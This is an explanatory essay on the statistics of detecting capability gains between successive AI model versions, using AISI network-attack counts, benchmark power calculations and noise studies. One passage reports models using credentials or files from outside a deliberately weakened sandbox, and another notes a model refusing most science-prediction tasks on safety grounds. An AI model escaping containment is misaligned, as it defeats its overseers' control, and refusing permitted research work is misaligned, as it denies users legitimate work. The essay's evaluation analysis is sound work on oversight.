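# Can capability gains between successive AI model versions be detected?

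## Comparing a new model version with the last one

When an AI developer finishes a new version of a language model, it usually measures the version's capability by running it on benchmarks and comparing its scores with an earlier model's. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is the average mark, most often the percentage solved. Scores are noisy because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and a different set of tasks would have produced a different average. A gap between two versions' scores may therefore come from a real difference in capability, noise, or both. These are harder to tell apart when versions come only weeks apart, because successive versions are then likely to differ less.

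### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A model must work through 32 stages, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the next best performer, did not finish it in any of its ten attempts.

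A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its development). The newer checkpoint finished six of ten attempts.

Zero, three, six looks like a steady climb. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check whether small counts like these could be luck. Suppose Opus 4.6 and the April Mythos Preview had exactly the same chance of finishing. Between them they made 20 attempts, with three successes, and there are 1,140 ways to place three successes among 20 attempts. In 240 of those, all three fall to the same model. So luck alone would produce a split this lopsided 240 times in 1,140, or 21% of the time. That share is the p-value. Applied to each pair of published counts, the test gives:

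| Comparison | Attempts finished | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview (April) | 0 of 10, 3 of 10 | 0.21 |
| Mythos Preview (April) and newer checkpoint (May) | 3 of 10, 6 of 10 | 0.37 |
| Opus 4.6 and newer checkpoint (May) | 0 of 10, 6 of 10 | 0.011 |

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when noise alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The change in capability from one version to the next is not significant at either step, but the total change across both steps easily is. Its p-value stays under 0.05 even after being multiplied by three, the usual correction for running three tests.

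The p-values of 0.21 and 0.37 don't show that nothing changed. Based on the counts, the most likely size of each step is 30 percentage points, which is a lot, but ten attempts are too few to rule out much. A 95% confidence interval is a range built so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated measurements. For the second step, it runs from roughly 12 points worse to 60 points better, so the data are compatible with no improvement or a very large one.

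Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If the true finishing rates were 30% and 60%, an experiment with ten attempts per model would reach significance only about one time in eight. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with a given power, usually 80%. With ten attempts per model and a true rate of 30% for the older checkpoint, the minimum detectable effect is about 65 percentage points, meaning the newer checkpoint would have to finish about 95% of the time.

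AISI also recorded how many stages each attempt completed, which is a finer measure than whether it finished. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 stages and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Whether that gap is statistically significant depends on how much the attempts varied, but AISI published only the averages and the range, not the standard deviation (the typical distance of one attempt from the average). If a finished attempt counts as 32 stages, the seven Mythos Preview attempts that didn't finish must have averaged just under 18, so the standard deviation across all ten is at least about 7 stages. If it was 7 for both models, the p-value for this first step is about 0.07, compared with 0.21 when only finished attempts are counted. It would fall below the conventional 0.05 threshold only if the Opus attempts varied noticeably less than that.

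### Where the noise comes from

The AISI case is unusual because its benchmark has a single task. Most benchmarks have hundreds of questions, and a run is one pass by a model through a question or the whole set. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, sets out the basic statistics for such benchmarks, treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The noise in a score then has two parts. Question-sampling error comes from testing on only these questions, and run-to-run variance is how much the score changes when the same test is repeated. Evaluators can reduce the noise from run-to-run variance by repeating runs, but this doesn't reduce question-sampling error. The ten attempts on one network in the AISI case therefore show only run-to-run variance, and don't show how the models would compare on another network.

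The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. For questions marked right or wrong, with score $s$ on $n$ questions, Miller gives it as

$$SE = \sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$$

and the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the gap between two models, the squared standard errors add. A paired comparison, which compares the models question by question on the same questions, gives a smaller error whenever the models tend to find the same questions hard. Size matters a great deal here. In Miller's worked example with two invented models, a gap of 2.5 points on a 5,000-question mathematics benchmark is significant, and a gap of 3.1 points on a 164-question coding benchmark is not.

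A large test can detect a gain in a single comparison. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic measured how many of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities its models could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. The formula gives a standard error of about 1.2 points for this 8.3-point gap, and a confidence interval from about 6 to 10.6 points. However, vulnerabilities in the same program are probably not independent, and the true error is larger when questions come in related groups. Miller found it more than three times larger on one reading benchmark, but even a threefold increase would leave this gap significant.

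Opus 5.5, though, belongs to a different line of Anthropic models, and the comparison would have come out differently against the previous Mythos, Mythos 5.1. The choice of reference model, the earlier model with which a new one is compared, can matter as much as the size of the test. The same article gives an example that measures behaviour rather than capability. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain a model) and counted how often each one used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. Even with this many scenarios, the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is well within the noise, while the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.1 is unmistakable.

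A developer using a moving baseline compares each model version only with the one before it, whereas a fixed baseline keeps the same reference model over many releases. In the network attack, the moving baseline gives p-values of 0.21 and 0.37, and using Opus 4.6 as a fixed baseline gives 0.011.

### The claim and its rivals

In the AISI pattern, the gain at each step is often too small to distinguish from measurement noise, but the gain over the whole series is clear. AISI's work on time horizons gives some support to the claim that this pattern is common. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon on its cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months. The uncertainty around some individual models is very wide, but the estimated doubling time stays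 between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

One good objection is that better measurement would show most steps, since ten attempts is a small number. If each model had made 100 attempts and the rates had stayed at 30% and 60%, there would be little doubt about the second step. The main weakness of this objection is the compute required. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, so 100 attempts could use 10 billion tokens per model on one task.

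There is evidence that tight token budgets, as well as noise, can hide gains between versions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average. The two oldest models levelled off early on that benchmark, while the later ones mostly kept improving, so the gap between versions can look smaller under a tight budget.

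The same researchers counted a task as unlocked only if a model solved it in at least two separate runs, which filters out lucky successes. Newer generations unlocked significantly more tasks on all six benchmarks, the original five plus a set of cyber tasks. This is decent support for better measurement, but the statistical model fits one trend across all the generations, and the Anthropic models in the main experiment run from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A significant trend over nine months would also be expected under the original claim, so it remains unclear whether a careful evaluator could have detected the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 alone.

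More runs also won't reveal a gain if the benchmark has become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's time-horizon suite on every attempt, even under a tight token limit. A better successor would get the same score on tasks like those.

Even a large capability gain can fall below a test's minimum detectable effect. AISI called Mythos Preview a step up over previous models, and both it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went well above the earlier trend in time horizons. Yet in the finishing counts, the step to Mythos Preview appears as zero against three, with a p-value of 0.21. This weakens the other rival claim, that missing small steps does little harm because the steps that matter are large. AISI also concluded from the newer checkpoint that notable jumps can come from later iterations of the same model, which is a reason not to rely on big launches.

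The two rival claims are compatible, and both could be right about some steps. Deciding between them and the original claim requires comparing the size of typical steps between versions with the minimum detectable effect of the tests that developers actually run.

### A year of releases

Anthropic's models show how quickly new versions arrive. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, except the announcement date for Mythos Preview, which comes from AISI, and the date of the last entry, which comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards.

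| Date | Version |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 |
| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 |
| 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 |
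| 7 October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

That is 14 release dates in 350 days, or about one every four weeks. The list mixes lines of different size and price, and a small Haiku model does not succeed an Opus. The Opus line alone had six versions, between six and eleven weeks apart. Other developers release models at a similar pace. TecAdmin (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days in November 2026. The pace may slow a little. Anthropic said on 30 November that it had moved the early training of its next model from November to January to give its safety work time to catch up, according to HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară*, which cites CNN.

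The pace matters because developers rely on comparisons with recent models to judge whether a new one is safe to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 states that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, since its Opus and Mythos models are more capable. Anthropic reported Mythos 5.1's results on misaligned behaviour relative to Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, which were all less than three months old.

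If an evaluator cleared every release that showed no significant gain over the previous version, the finishing counts for The Last Ones would have led them to clear both Mythos Preview in April and the newer checkpoint in May, even with every test calculated correctly. They would have found the significant gain (p = 0.011) only by also comparing the newer checkpoint with Opus 4.6.

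## Power calculations for one step and for a series of steps

AISI's counts came from ten attempts at one task, but a benchmark with hundreds of questions can also show a clearly significant gain over the whole series when no single step is significant. How often that happens depends mostly on the ratio of the true gain per step to the standard error of a score.

### How many questions one comparison needs

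Miller also gives a formula for how much a paired comparison reduces the error of the gap between two scores:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two models' per-question marks. If each model's overall score has a standard error of 2 points, the gap between the scores has a standard error of 2.8 points when the models answer different questions, and 2 points when they answer the same questions and $r$ is 0.5.

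Before running a test, an evaluator can work backwards and ask how many questions it would take to detect a given gain. Miller's formula is

$$n = V\left(\frac{z_{\text{sig}} + z_{\text{pow}}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the gain to detect and $V$ is the variance of the difference between the models on one question. For an old and a new version,

$$V = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}{K_{\text{old}}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{K_{\text{new}}}$$

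The first term, $\omega^2$, comes from the choice of questions, since one model's advantage over the other varies from question to question. The $\sigma^2$ terms are run-to-run variance and shrink as each model gives more answers, $K$, per question. For 5% significance, $z_{\text{sig}}$ is 1.96, and for 80% power, $z_{\text{pow}}$ is 0.84.

A measured gap is significant when it exceeds 1.96 of its standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, noise would push the measured gap below this threshold half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, so the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors of the difference. The required number of questions is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many questions.

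Miller's first worked example sets run-to-run variance to zero, $\omega^2$ to 1/9 and the gain to 3 points, which gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969 questions. The 1/9 looks like an arithmetic error. It is meant to describe two models whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5, but those conditions give a variance of 1/12, which requires about 727 questions. A variance of 1/9 would match a correlation of one third. The inputs are invented, and the advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions doesn't depend on them.

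The other example has only 198 questions, with a run-to-run variance of 1/6 for each model. The minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. (Putting 198 into the formula gives 13.3 and 7.6.) Even unlimited repeats would only lower the minimum detectable effect to 6.6 points. Asking 1,980 questions once each would require the same number of answers as asking 198 questions ten times each, but would lower it to 4.2 points. Repeating runs makes sense mainly when good questions are scarce, as they often are for long agentic tasks.

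*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of drift between models in persistent memory, includes a test with too few items. One change to the set-up moved the drift measure by 0.009 on 172 paired items (p = 0.46). The minimum detectable effect was about 0.033, nearly four times the observed change, and detecting a change of 0.009 would have taken 10 to 15 times as many items. The data fit no effect and an effect too small to detect about equally well.

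Widely used benchmarks have had the same problem. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the minimum detectable effect of popular language-understanding test sets and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. To estimate its power, they chose a plausible gain and rate of agreement between the models, simulated many sets of results, and calculated the share in which the test was significant in the right direction. Six of their nine test sets are below, with gains in percentage points.

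| Test set | Questions | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 0.56 | 2.23 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

On the three smallest sets, the typical claimed gain was well below what the test could reliably detect. On the other six it was above that level, which gives some support to the view that many steps are detectable with a decent test. But the claimed gains often came from comparisons with models weaker than the best at the time, which makes them look larger. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons had adequate power. The models are from 2020 and mostly from different research groups, so the table is better evidence about how large a test has to be than about how large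 today's steps are.

### One step, last against first, and a fitted line

Now take a series of $n$ versions, each truly $d$ points better than the one before. Every score has a standard error of $s$, and the errors are independent. A test's expected z is the true effect divided by the standard error of the estimated effect, and its power depends on how far that value is above 1.96.

For one step, the gain is $d$ and the standard error of the gap is $s\sqrt{2}$, so

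$$z_{\text{step}} = \frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}$$

An evaluator who compares the last version with the first, $k = n-1$ steps apart, has $k$ times the gain and the same noise, because the comparison still involves only two scores:

$$z_{\text{ends}} = \frac{kd}{s\sqrt{2}}$$

It is also possible to use every score by fitting a straight line through all $n$ versions and testing whether its slope is zero. Number the versions 1 to $n$. The standard error of a least-squares slope is $s$ divided by the square root of the sum of squared distances of those numbers from their mean. For equally spaced versions that sum is $n(n^2-1)/12$, which gives

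$$z_{\text{line}} = \frac{d}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n(n^2-1)}{12}}$$

Suppose there are six versions, and both $d$ and $s$ are 2 points. A score of 70% on a benchmark of about 525 questions has a standard error of 2 points.

| Test | True gain | Expected z | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2 points | 0.71 | 11% |
| Last version against first | 10 points | 3.54 | 94% |
| Line through all six versions | 2 points per step | 4.18 | 99% |

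With 11% power per step, a series of five steps produces about 0.55 significant results on average. In a little over half of such series, no step reaches significance. In about half of all series, no step reaches significance but the last version is significantly better than the first, which is the AISI pattern. The newer model scores lower than its predecessor in 24% of comparisons, although every version is a real improvement.

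A significant step would also exaggerate the size of the gain. The measured gap has to exceed 5.5 points to be significant, so a true gain of 2 points reaches significance only when chance inflates the measurement by more than 3.5 points. When that happens, the measured gap averages 6.9 points, more than three times the true gain. Card and colleagues describe this exaggeration as a general feature of weak tests. A developer that reported only its significant steps would therefore overstate its gains.

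Detecting a gain with 80% power requires it to be 2.8 × √2, or about four, standard errors of a single score, whether the comparison is between consecutive versions or between the first and last in a series. If one release adds that much, the gain is detectable in a single step, and comparing with an older model helps little. The gap between the two vulnerability scores that Anthropic published for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 was about ten standard errors. If each release adds only one standard error, an evaluator has to compare with the model four versions back, or eight versions back if each adds half a standard error.

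An evaluator can also reduce the noise by adding questions or averaging several benchmarks. To detect a single 2-point step with 80% power on separate questions, the benchmark would have to grow from 525 questions to about 8,200. If sixteen benchmarks of the original size all had the same true gain, with independent errors, their average would have about 81% power for one step. Developers often report a dozen or more benchmarks, so this is a serious argument that most steps are detectable. The argument is weaker when gains are concentrated in a few areas, or when someone picks out the significant results afterwards instead of testing the average.

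Suppose neighbouring versions answer the same questions and find largely the same ones hard, so that their success rates correlate at 0.9, with difficulty spread evenly as in the earlier examples. By Miller's formula, detecting a 2-point difference then takes about 6,900 questions answered once, 980 answered ten times, or 390 answered a hundred times. The last option needs only a modest benchmark but about 39,000 answers per model, which is practical for short questions but mostly not for tasks on which each attempt uses millions of tokens.

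The 2-point step is an assumption and has to be chosen independently of the result under test. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns against computing power from the observed gap, since that mostly restates the p-value. Jarmak advises starting from the smallest difference that would change a decision and treating a comparison that can't detect it as inconclusive.

### The same gain in more releases

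If the series had gained its 10 points in a single release instead of over five steps, the gain would be easy to detect. The table divides the same gain equally among different numbers of releases, keeping the standard error at 2 points.

| Releases | Gain per release | Power at each release | Expected number of significant steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 94% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 5 points | 42% | 0.85 |
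| 3 | 3.3 points | 22% | 0.65 |
| 5 | 2 points | 11% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1 point | 6% | 0.64 |

Power falls fastest at the start, from 94% to 42% when a developer splits one release into two. The small rise in the last row comes from false alarms. Even with no gain, ten tests at the 5% level would produce an average of about 0.5 significant results. With ten releases, about one in six of the significant results would show the new version getting worse.

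A developer could cause this without intending to. If it released versions more often for commercial reasons and used the same benchmark with the same care each time, significant gains could become rare even though capability rose as fast as before. Under a rule that calls for extra safety testing only after a significant gain over the previous version, the faster schedule would trigger less testing.

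Frequent releases make the trend easier to detect, even though they make each step harder to detect, provided that the evaluator runs the same test on every version and keeps the scores. With ten releases, the line is fitted to eleven scores, and the expected z rises from 4.18 to 5.24 because every release adds a measurement.

### Cups of coffee

Version 3 may be distinguishable from version 1 even if version 2 is indistinguishable from both. Unlike equality, indistinguishability does not necessarily carry over from each pair of successive versions to the whole series. Economists met the same problem in the study of preferences, where the usual theory assumed that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C.

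*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) dropped that assumption. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) reproduces Luce's example of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If 401 cups run from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the last, the person will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but will still prefer the first cup to the last.

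Luce's name for this kind of ranking is a semiorder. In the simplest version, each item has a value $u$ and there is a fixed threshold $\delta$, and $x$ ranks above $y$ only if

$$u(x) > u(y) + \delta$$

Items closer together than the threshold count as indifferent. Benchmark scores with a common standard error work the same way, with a threshold of 1.96 × √2 standard errors, or 5.5 points in the example. If three versions scored 60, 64 and 68, then 60 and 64 would not differ significantly, nor would 64 and 68, but 60 and 68 would. If one version is significantly better than a second, and the second is significantly better than a third, then the first is also significantly better than the third, because two gains of more than 5.5 points add up to more than 11.

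The analogy has limits. Suzuki notes that Luce meant the semiorder as a non-statistical counterpart to the just noticeable difference of psychophysics, whereas a significance test can give different answers when repeated. A taster's threshold is also fixed, while an evaluator can lower the threshold by adding questions. Steps must then be smaller to go undetected, but with any finite test, a long enough series of them will still add up to a large change that no comparison of successive versions detects.

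This is why five successive reports of "no significant change" don't show that the total change is zero, or even small. To show that a step is small, an evaluator needs an equivalence test that rules out differences larger than a margin set in advance. Even then, the margins add up across steps, so the total change could be larger than any single margin.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumed equal steps, which are unlikely in real releases and close to the worst case for detecting any one step. If the 10 points came as one step of 6 and four of 1, the evaluator would detect the large step 56% of the time and each small one 6% of the time. If the whole gain came at one release, the evaluator would detect that step 94% of the time. Timing would not affect the comparison of last with first, which depends only on the total, but it would affect the fitted line. A 10-point jump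 in the middle of the series raises the line's expected z to 5.4, while a jump at the last release lowers it to 3.0, for a power of 85%. Comparing the newest model with an old reference model is therefore a better test for a sudden gain in the newest model than fitting a line.

Assuming independent errors is a worse approximation, because evaluators usually give every version the same questions, which makes the errors correlate. If the errors of any two scores have a correlation of 0.5, every z in the example rises by a factor of 1.41, and the power for one step rises from 11% to 17%. The power for one step would reach 80% only at a correlation of about 0.94.

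Run-to-run variance limits that correlation. When difficulty is spread evenly and each model answers once, even two models whose chances of success match on every question correlate at only one third. Power for the 2-point step would then be 14%. Paired comparisons therefore help much more after the evaluator has averaged away some of the run-to-run variance, and experiments are needed to measure how large that variance is for current models. Neighbouring versions probably also resemble each other more than distant ones, so pairing should help the single step somewhat more than the comparison of last with first. If the correlations were 0.6 between neighbours and 0.3 between the first and last versions, the power would be 20% for the single step and 99% for the comparison of last with first.

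Pairing also requires the test itself to stay the same. Jarmak describes a planned comparison of two set-ups, only one of which altered the code repository before the system saw it. The task names matched but the tasks were different, so the pairing was invalid. A new prompt, a larger token budget or a better agent framework would cause the same problem between model releases. Such a change would shift the score of every later version. Comparisons between successive versions would count the shift once, as a capability gain at the release where it happened, but every later comparison with the original model would include it. A fixed baseline therefore requires rerunning the old model under the new conditions, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn it.

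Evaluators also rarely know the standard error in advance. If they estimate it from how far the six scores scatter around the line, the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.78, and the line's power falls from 99% to about 87%. Jarmak's comparison on five tasks had a test statistic of 2.41, which would be significant if the noise were known. Because the noise had to be estimated from only five differences, the result fell short of the higher threshold. The scatter around a line also includes real unevenness between versions as well as measurement noise.

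Small pilots tend to underestimate how much results vary between items. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), which tested language models on cleaning up code recovered from compiled programs, planned its sample size from a pilot of five items. When the researchers extended the sample to twelve, the new items varied more than the original five, and the minimum detectable effect on one task was 0.133, larger than projected. The original plan also could not have detected any effect, because it required p < 0.05 from a test whose smallest possible p-value with five pairs is 0.0625. Two other effects were significant at intermediate sample sizes but disappeared as the sample grew. One was +0.054 (p = 0.021) on 12 items and −0.005 on 25.

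Larger pilots can do much better. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Card and colleagues found that the gaps between models and their rates of agreement on the validation questions had a correlation of 0.99 with those on the test questions. Developers who run the same benchmarks at each release should be in a similar position, since they have question-by-question results for many earlier versions. They could calculate how small a gain a test can detect before using it to judge the next model.

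Neighbouring steps also share a model. If version 3 gets a lucky score, the step from 2 to 3 looks too large and the step from 3 to 4 looks too small by the same amount. With independent errors in the scores, the errors in neighbouring differences correlate at −0.5. Choosing among several checkpoints by benchmark score makes this worse, because the chosen checkpoint is more likely to have had a lucky score, and the next version is then compared with that inflated score.

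The negative correlation also makes the series informative. When an evaluator adds up the five steps, the scores of the versions in between cancel and only the errors of the first and last remain, so the standard error of the total stays at 2.8 points however long the series is. The correlation also makes an unbroken run of gains stronger evidence of improvement. If there were no real improvement, five independent differences would all be positive once in 32 series, but six scores would rise in perfect order only once in 720.

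The errors cancel only if each version has a single score that is used throughout. Suppose each release comes with a new set of questions, and the developer runs both the new version and the previous one on it. Every version in the middle then has two scores with separate errors, so nothing cancels. The standard error of the summed gain grows with each step, reaching 6.3 points after five, and the power to detect the same 10-point gain falls from 94% to 35%. Comparing each version only with the previous one, on questions that change each time, can therefore fail to detect the total gain as well as the individual steps, unless someone also runs the first and last versions on the same questions.

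## Experiments that run the same model many times

The calculations above took the standard error of a score as given. Several research groups have measured the noise directly by giving one model the same test many times and recording how much its scores varied.

### Ten runs on 500 coding tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues from GitHub on which automated tests check each fix. A coding agent is a language model together with the software that gives it tools and returns the results. The researchers combined three openly available models, two kinds of agent software and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. Temperature controls how much chance goes into choosing each token. At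 0, the model should always choose the most probable one.

The standard deviation of the score across identical runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At the median standard deviation, two equally capable models run once each would score at least 2 points apart in about a third of comparisons.

The sample-size formula from the previous section, with runs in place of questions, gives the number of runs needed for 80% power:

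| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per model to detect 2 points | Runs per model to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points (lowest) | 2 | 8 |
| 1.5 points (median) | 9 | 36 |
| 1.8 points (highest) | 13 | 51 |

By the same formula, a single run of each model can detect a gain of about 6 points at the median noise level, and ten runs can detect about 1.9. Some steps are much larger than that. One of the three models, DeepSWE-preview, is a version of another, Qwen3-32B, with further training on coding. At the recommended temperatures it scored 15.0 points above its parent with one kind of agent software and 10.5 points above it with the other. (At temperature 0 the gaps were +4.0 and −3.1, so the settings decided even the direction of the step.)

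An evaluator can also estimate this noise without repeating anything. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that a simple model of how difficulty varies between questions predicts the noise on many benchmarks. For a score $p$ on $N$ questions, it implies a standard deviation between runs of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{2N}}$$

For the twelve combinations, this gives standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.5 points. The measured values spread more widely, but a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. All twelve are within the range that this uncertainty would produce, so the 0.7 was probably due to chance. A standard deviation near 1.5 points is therefore a reasonable assumption when planning a test on a benchmark like this one.

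### Fifty-two runs on one task

A benchmark of 500 tasks averages out most of the luck on any single task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) instead reports experiments that repeated one task many times. Agents had to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score was the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights that the agents never saw. The starting program scored 0.7148.

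One comparison tested a planned upgrade from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3. Three kinds of agent software ran 52 times with each model, and the researchers excluded runs that failed or broke the task's data rules. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0.0066 to 0.0115. This gain is 7.1 standard errors from zero, so it is not in doubt. But it was only 0.87 of the standard deviation between identical runs, and if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time.

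Detecting this gain with 80% power takes about 21 runs of each model. An earlier comparison of the same models, with eight runs of one and nine of the other, found a gain of 0.0075, which was 1.7 standard errors from zero and not statistically significant.

The figure of 21 runs is for a test with one task. If 21 different tasks each showed the same gain with the same noise, one run on each would have the same power, and the result would apply to more than flight delays.

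### Thirty runs and a single run

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) compared prompting methods on one model, and models under one prompting method, running each set-up thirty times on each task. They planned around a difference of 5 points, which they took to be typical of claims in the literature, and expected a standard deviation of about 4 points in moderately noisy cases. At that noise level, thirty runs of each model can detect a gap of about 2.9 points with 80% power. With one run of each, the gap would have to be about 16 points.

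The 2026 revision of the study covers twelve models on six sets of 50 to 109 questions. The twelve include two successive versions of each of two small OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 62.2 points, up 5.6 from GPT-5 mini's 56.6, while GPT-5.4 nano averaged 45.3, down 5.6 from GPT-5 nano's 50.9. The confidence intervals do not overlap in either pair.

However, those intervals cover only the variation between thirty runs on the same questions, so they can make a result look more certain than it is. With so few questions, the choice of questions could give each gap a standard error of up to about 3.3 points in an unpaired comparison, and a 5.6-point gap would then not be statistically significant. A paired comparison would reduce that error, perhaps by enough to make the gap significant.

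By contrast, *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 116 tasks with one run on each. An agent reads descriptions of a set of laboratory experiments and ranks them by expected result, and the score is the correlation between its ranking and the real one. On the 100 public tasks, thirteen model configurations fell into two tiers, one scoring between 0.393 and 0.478 and the other between 0.227 and 0.315.

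Of the 78 possible pairs, 17 differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons. All 17 were between tiers, so the order within each tier was unresolved. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.308 and did not differ significantly even from the best configuration, which scored 0.17 higher.

This study includes two consecutive releases, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Both were in the upper tier, and the design could not rank one above the other. More runs might not have fixed this, because Opus 5.5 refused most of the tasks on safety grounds and so had far fewer scores.

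### What the noise consists of

A large share of the noise in these experiments comes from randomness in the answers a model samples. With one type of agent software, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the coding tasks on an average run. Across five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so it would succeed on some attempts and fail on others for about 37% of tasks.

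In ReasonBENCH's estimate for whole benchmarks, about a quarter of the variation between individual marks remained unexplained after accounting for the benchmark, the model, the question and how they interact. Only 0.6% came from whole runs going better or worse than others. Sampled answers vary question by question, though, so their effect is probably in the unexplained quarter.

The choice of tasks adds about as much noise to a single model's score as run-to-run variation does. For a score of 35% on 500 tasks, Miller's formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points. Run-to-run variation was measured at about 1.5 points. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total, so the choice of tasks must also contribute about 1.5. Rerunning the same tasks doesn't measure this part. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, and one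 gets 50 right and the other 52. The second would score higher on every rerun, but either could score higher on another 100 questions of the same kind.

Related questions make this worse, and they more than tripled the standard error on one of Miller's benchmarks. Wang's estimates omit the correction for them, which could matter for SWE-bench Verified because its 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects.

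The computing environment also adds noise. At temperature 0 a model should give the same answer every time, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at that setting, no smaller than at the usual settings. They attribute this to rounding errors, parallel processing and the grouping of requests on a server, but did not measure each cause separately. Small differences grow quickly in long tasks. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. The model then phrased its next thought slightly differently in each run, searched different locations for the faulty code, and succeeded in only one.

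Lowering the temperature may not reduce the total noise. On CRUXEval, a benchmark of code understanding, Wang found the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8 most of it was run-to-run variance, and at 0.2 most of it was question-sampling error. A model at low temperature repeats the same right and wrong answers across runs, so chance variation appears as differences between questions instead of between runs.

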